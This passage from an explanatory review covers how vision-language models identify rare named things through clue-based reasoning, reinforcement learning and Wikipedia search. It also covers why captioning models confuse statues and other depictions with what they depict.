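Step-by-step reasoning can also help a model find the name, if it looks for the right details. Min and colleagues give the example of a painting of two bearded men. A model that described the robes and the dim room identified the men as two scholars. Another model identified two keys beside the seated man, linked them to Saint Peter, whose symbol is keys, and named the picture correctly.

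In one experiment, researchers inserted text into reasoning that had led a model to a wrong name. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight tries, so it was able to produce the right name. Inserting a distinctive clue just before the first wrong guess raised the share of right answers by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing. Inserting a general description of the picture there raised it by 2.1 points. When the text was inserted after the wrong guess, the clue raised the share by 7.2 points and the description did not raise it.

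The clue is stronger evidence than a description because it fits few things other than the right one, while a description fits many. However, the experiment somewhat favors clues, because a strong language model wrote them knowing the answer, and Min and colleagues kept only those from which another model could name the thing without seeing the picture.

Training models to look for such clues achieved much less. Min and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct names and gave extra credit to the words in the reasoning that stated a clue. On WorldVQA, the smaller of two models rose from 17.5% to 19.0% and the larger from 20.5% to 22.3%. Rewarding correct names alone brought them to 18.3% and 21.1%, and the remaining gains of 0.7 and 1.2 points are about the size of the variation between runs. The training was not meant to teach new names, and the models already knew few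 of the rare names that fill the test.

### Looking the name up

A model can still search for a name it has never learned. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) studies this for entity linking, the task of matching a mention in a text to the right Wikipedia page. For example, a Japanese text may mention only a "cruise ship", while the picture beside it shows the name Diamond Princess on the hull. The paper's test covers Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese.

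One study measured rarity in 15 ways, such as Wikipedia page views, article length and the number of languages with an article, and looked at the rarest 5% by each measure. Cultural Pangea, the best earlier system, scored 81.1% overall but about 43% on the things with the fewest page views. It did nearly as badly on things with few entries in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, but these were largely different things. On average, two of the 15 rarest groups shared only 37% of their members. The 2016 withdrawal of Indian banknotes, for instance, has a detailed article but few database links. Any single count, including a word count, therefore misses many of the things that models find hard.

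The researchers then let models search the English Wikipedia up to 20 times. The table shows accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on the full test.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 84.2% | 87.9% |

Reasoning alone made no significant difference on rare things. Search alone helped with rare things but slightly lowered overall performance, apparently because a model that can't judge what it finds is easily misled. Combining the two worked best, reaching 63.9% on the 5% of things with articles in the fewest languages, compared with 47.6% for Cultural Pangea. Part of that lead comes from the stronger starting model, Qwen3-VL, which beat Cultural Pangea overall even without search or reasoning. The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, did worse with search whether or not it reasoned.

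Searching is harder for a captioning model than for these systems, which start from a text that mentions the thing. A captioning model has only a photograph, so it has to describe the thing in words before it can search, and a vague description finds the wrong page. Even with a text, failed searches caused 72% of the best system's remaining errors.

Search doesn't remove the disadvantage of rare things either. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tests a system with access to Wikipedia on ViQuAE. The system answered 74.3% of questions about things with more than 10,000 page views a month and 41.2% of questions about things with fewer than 100. Missing Wikipedia entries accounted for only 26% of the failures, so they can't fully explain the gap, although the paper attributes it to them because a second system had nearly the same gap.

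Very recent things are an extreme case because the training data can't contain them. *Worldwide LiveVQA* collects pictures from news, videos and academic sites between August and December 2025. Without search, fifteen models scored close to chance on them. Search improved their scores, but they did nearly twice as well in English as in other languages. Training on the new pictures improved recall, but rephrasing the question or flipping the picture undid much of the gain, so names learned this way seem tied to particular images and wordings.

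Vo and colleagues also tried giving models the help they lacked. A classifier predicted from a model's internal state why it was about to fail, and GPT-5 then provided the name, a relevant fact, a reworded question or a repaired image. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points, but much of that gain came from GPT-5's knowledge.

### Statues, toys and drawings

A longer list of names or a search engine would not obviously fix the mistake in the 2016 statue caption, because nothing would trigger a search when a model identifies a statue as a living person. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) tests this kind of confusion with RoLA, a set of pictures of real objects and look-alikes in several categories. It reports that models such as CLIP often struggle to tell the two apart.

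CLIP has no language prior, so the confusion must come from what it has learned about the pictures or the words for them. A captioning model that uses CLIP as its image encoder could therefore start with poor evidence that a figure is made of stone, before it chooses between "man" and "statue".

The study also looks for a general difference between real things and look-alikes. For each category $k$, it takes the average CLIP vector $\mu_k$ of the look-alikes and of the real objects, and subtracts one from the other. To test a category $c$, it averages these differences over the other $K-1$ categories:

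$$d_c = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq c} \left( \mu_k^{\text{look-alike}} - \mu_k^{\text{real}} \right)$$

If the direction $d_c$ separates real dogs from toy dogs even though it was computed without any dog examples, CLIP's vectors contain a general signal for "not the real thing". A model could use this signal to tell a statue from what it depicts, even if its training data contained few statues.

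Captions may teach models to ignore visual signs that an image shows a depiction. People often, and reasonably, call a depiction by the name of its subject. The right answer for the painting of the two bearded men was "Saints Peter and Paul", although the picture shows paint on canvas. If photographs of a statue of Saint Peter have the caption "Saint Peter", a model learns to use the same words for the statue and the man. More captions like that would strengthen the habit without raising the count for "statue", however many statues the photographs showed.
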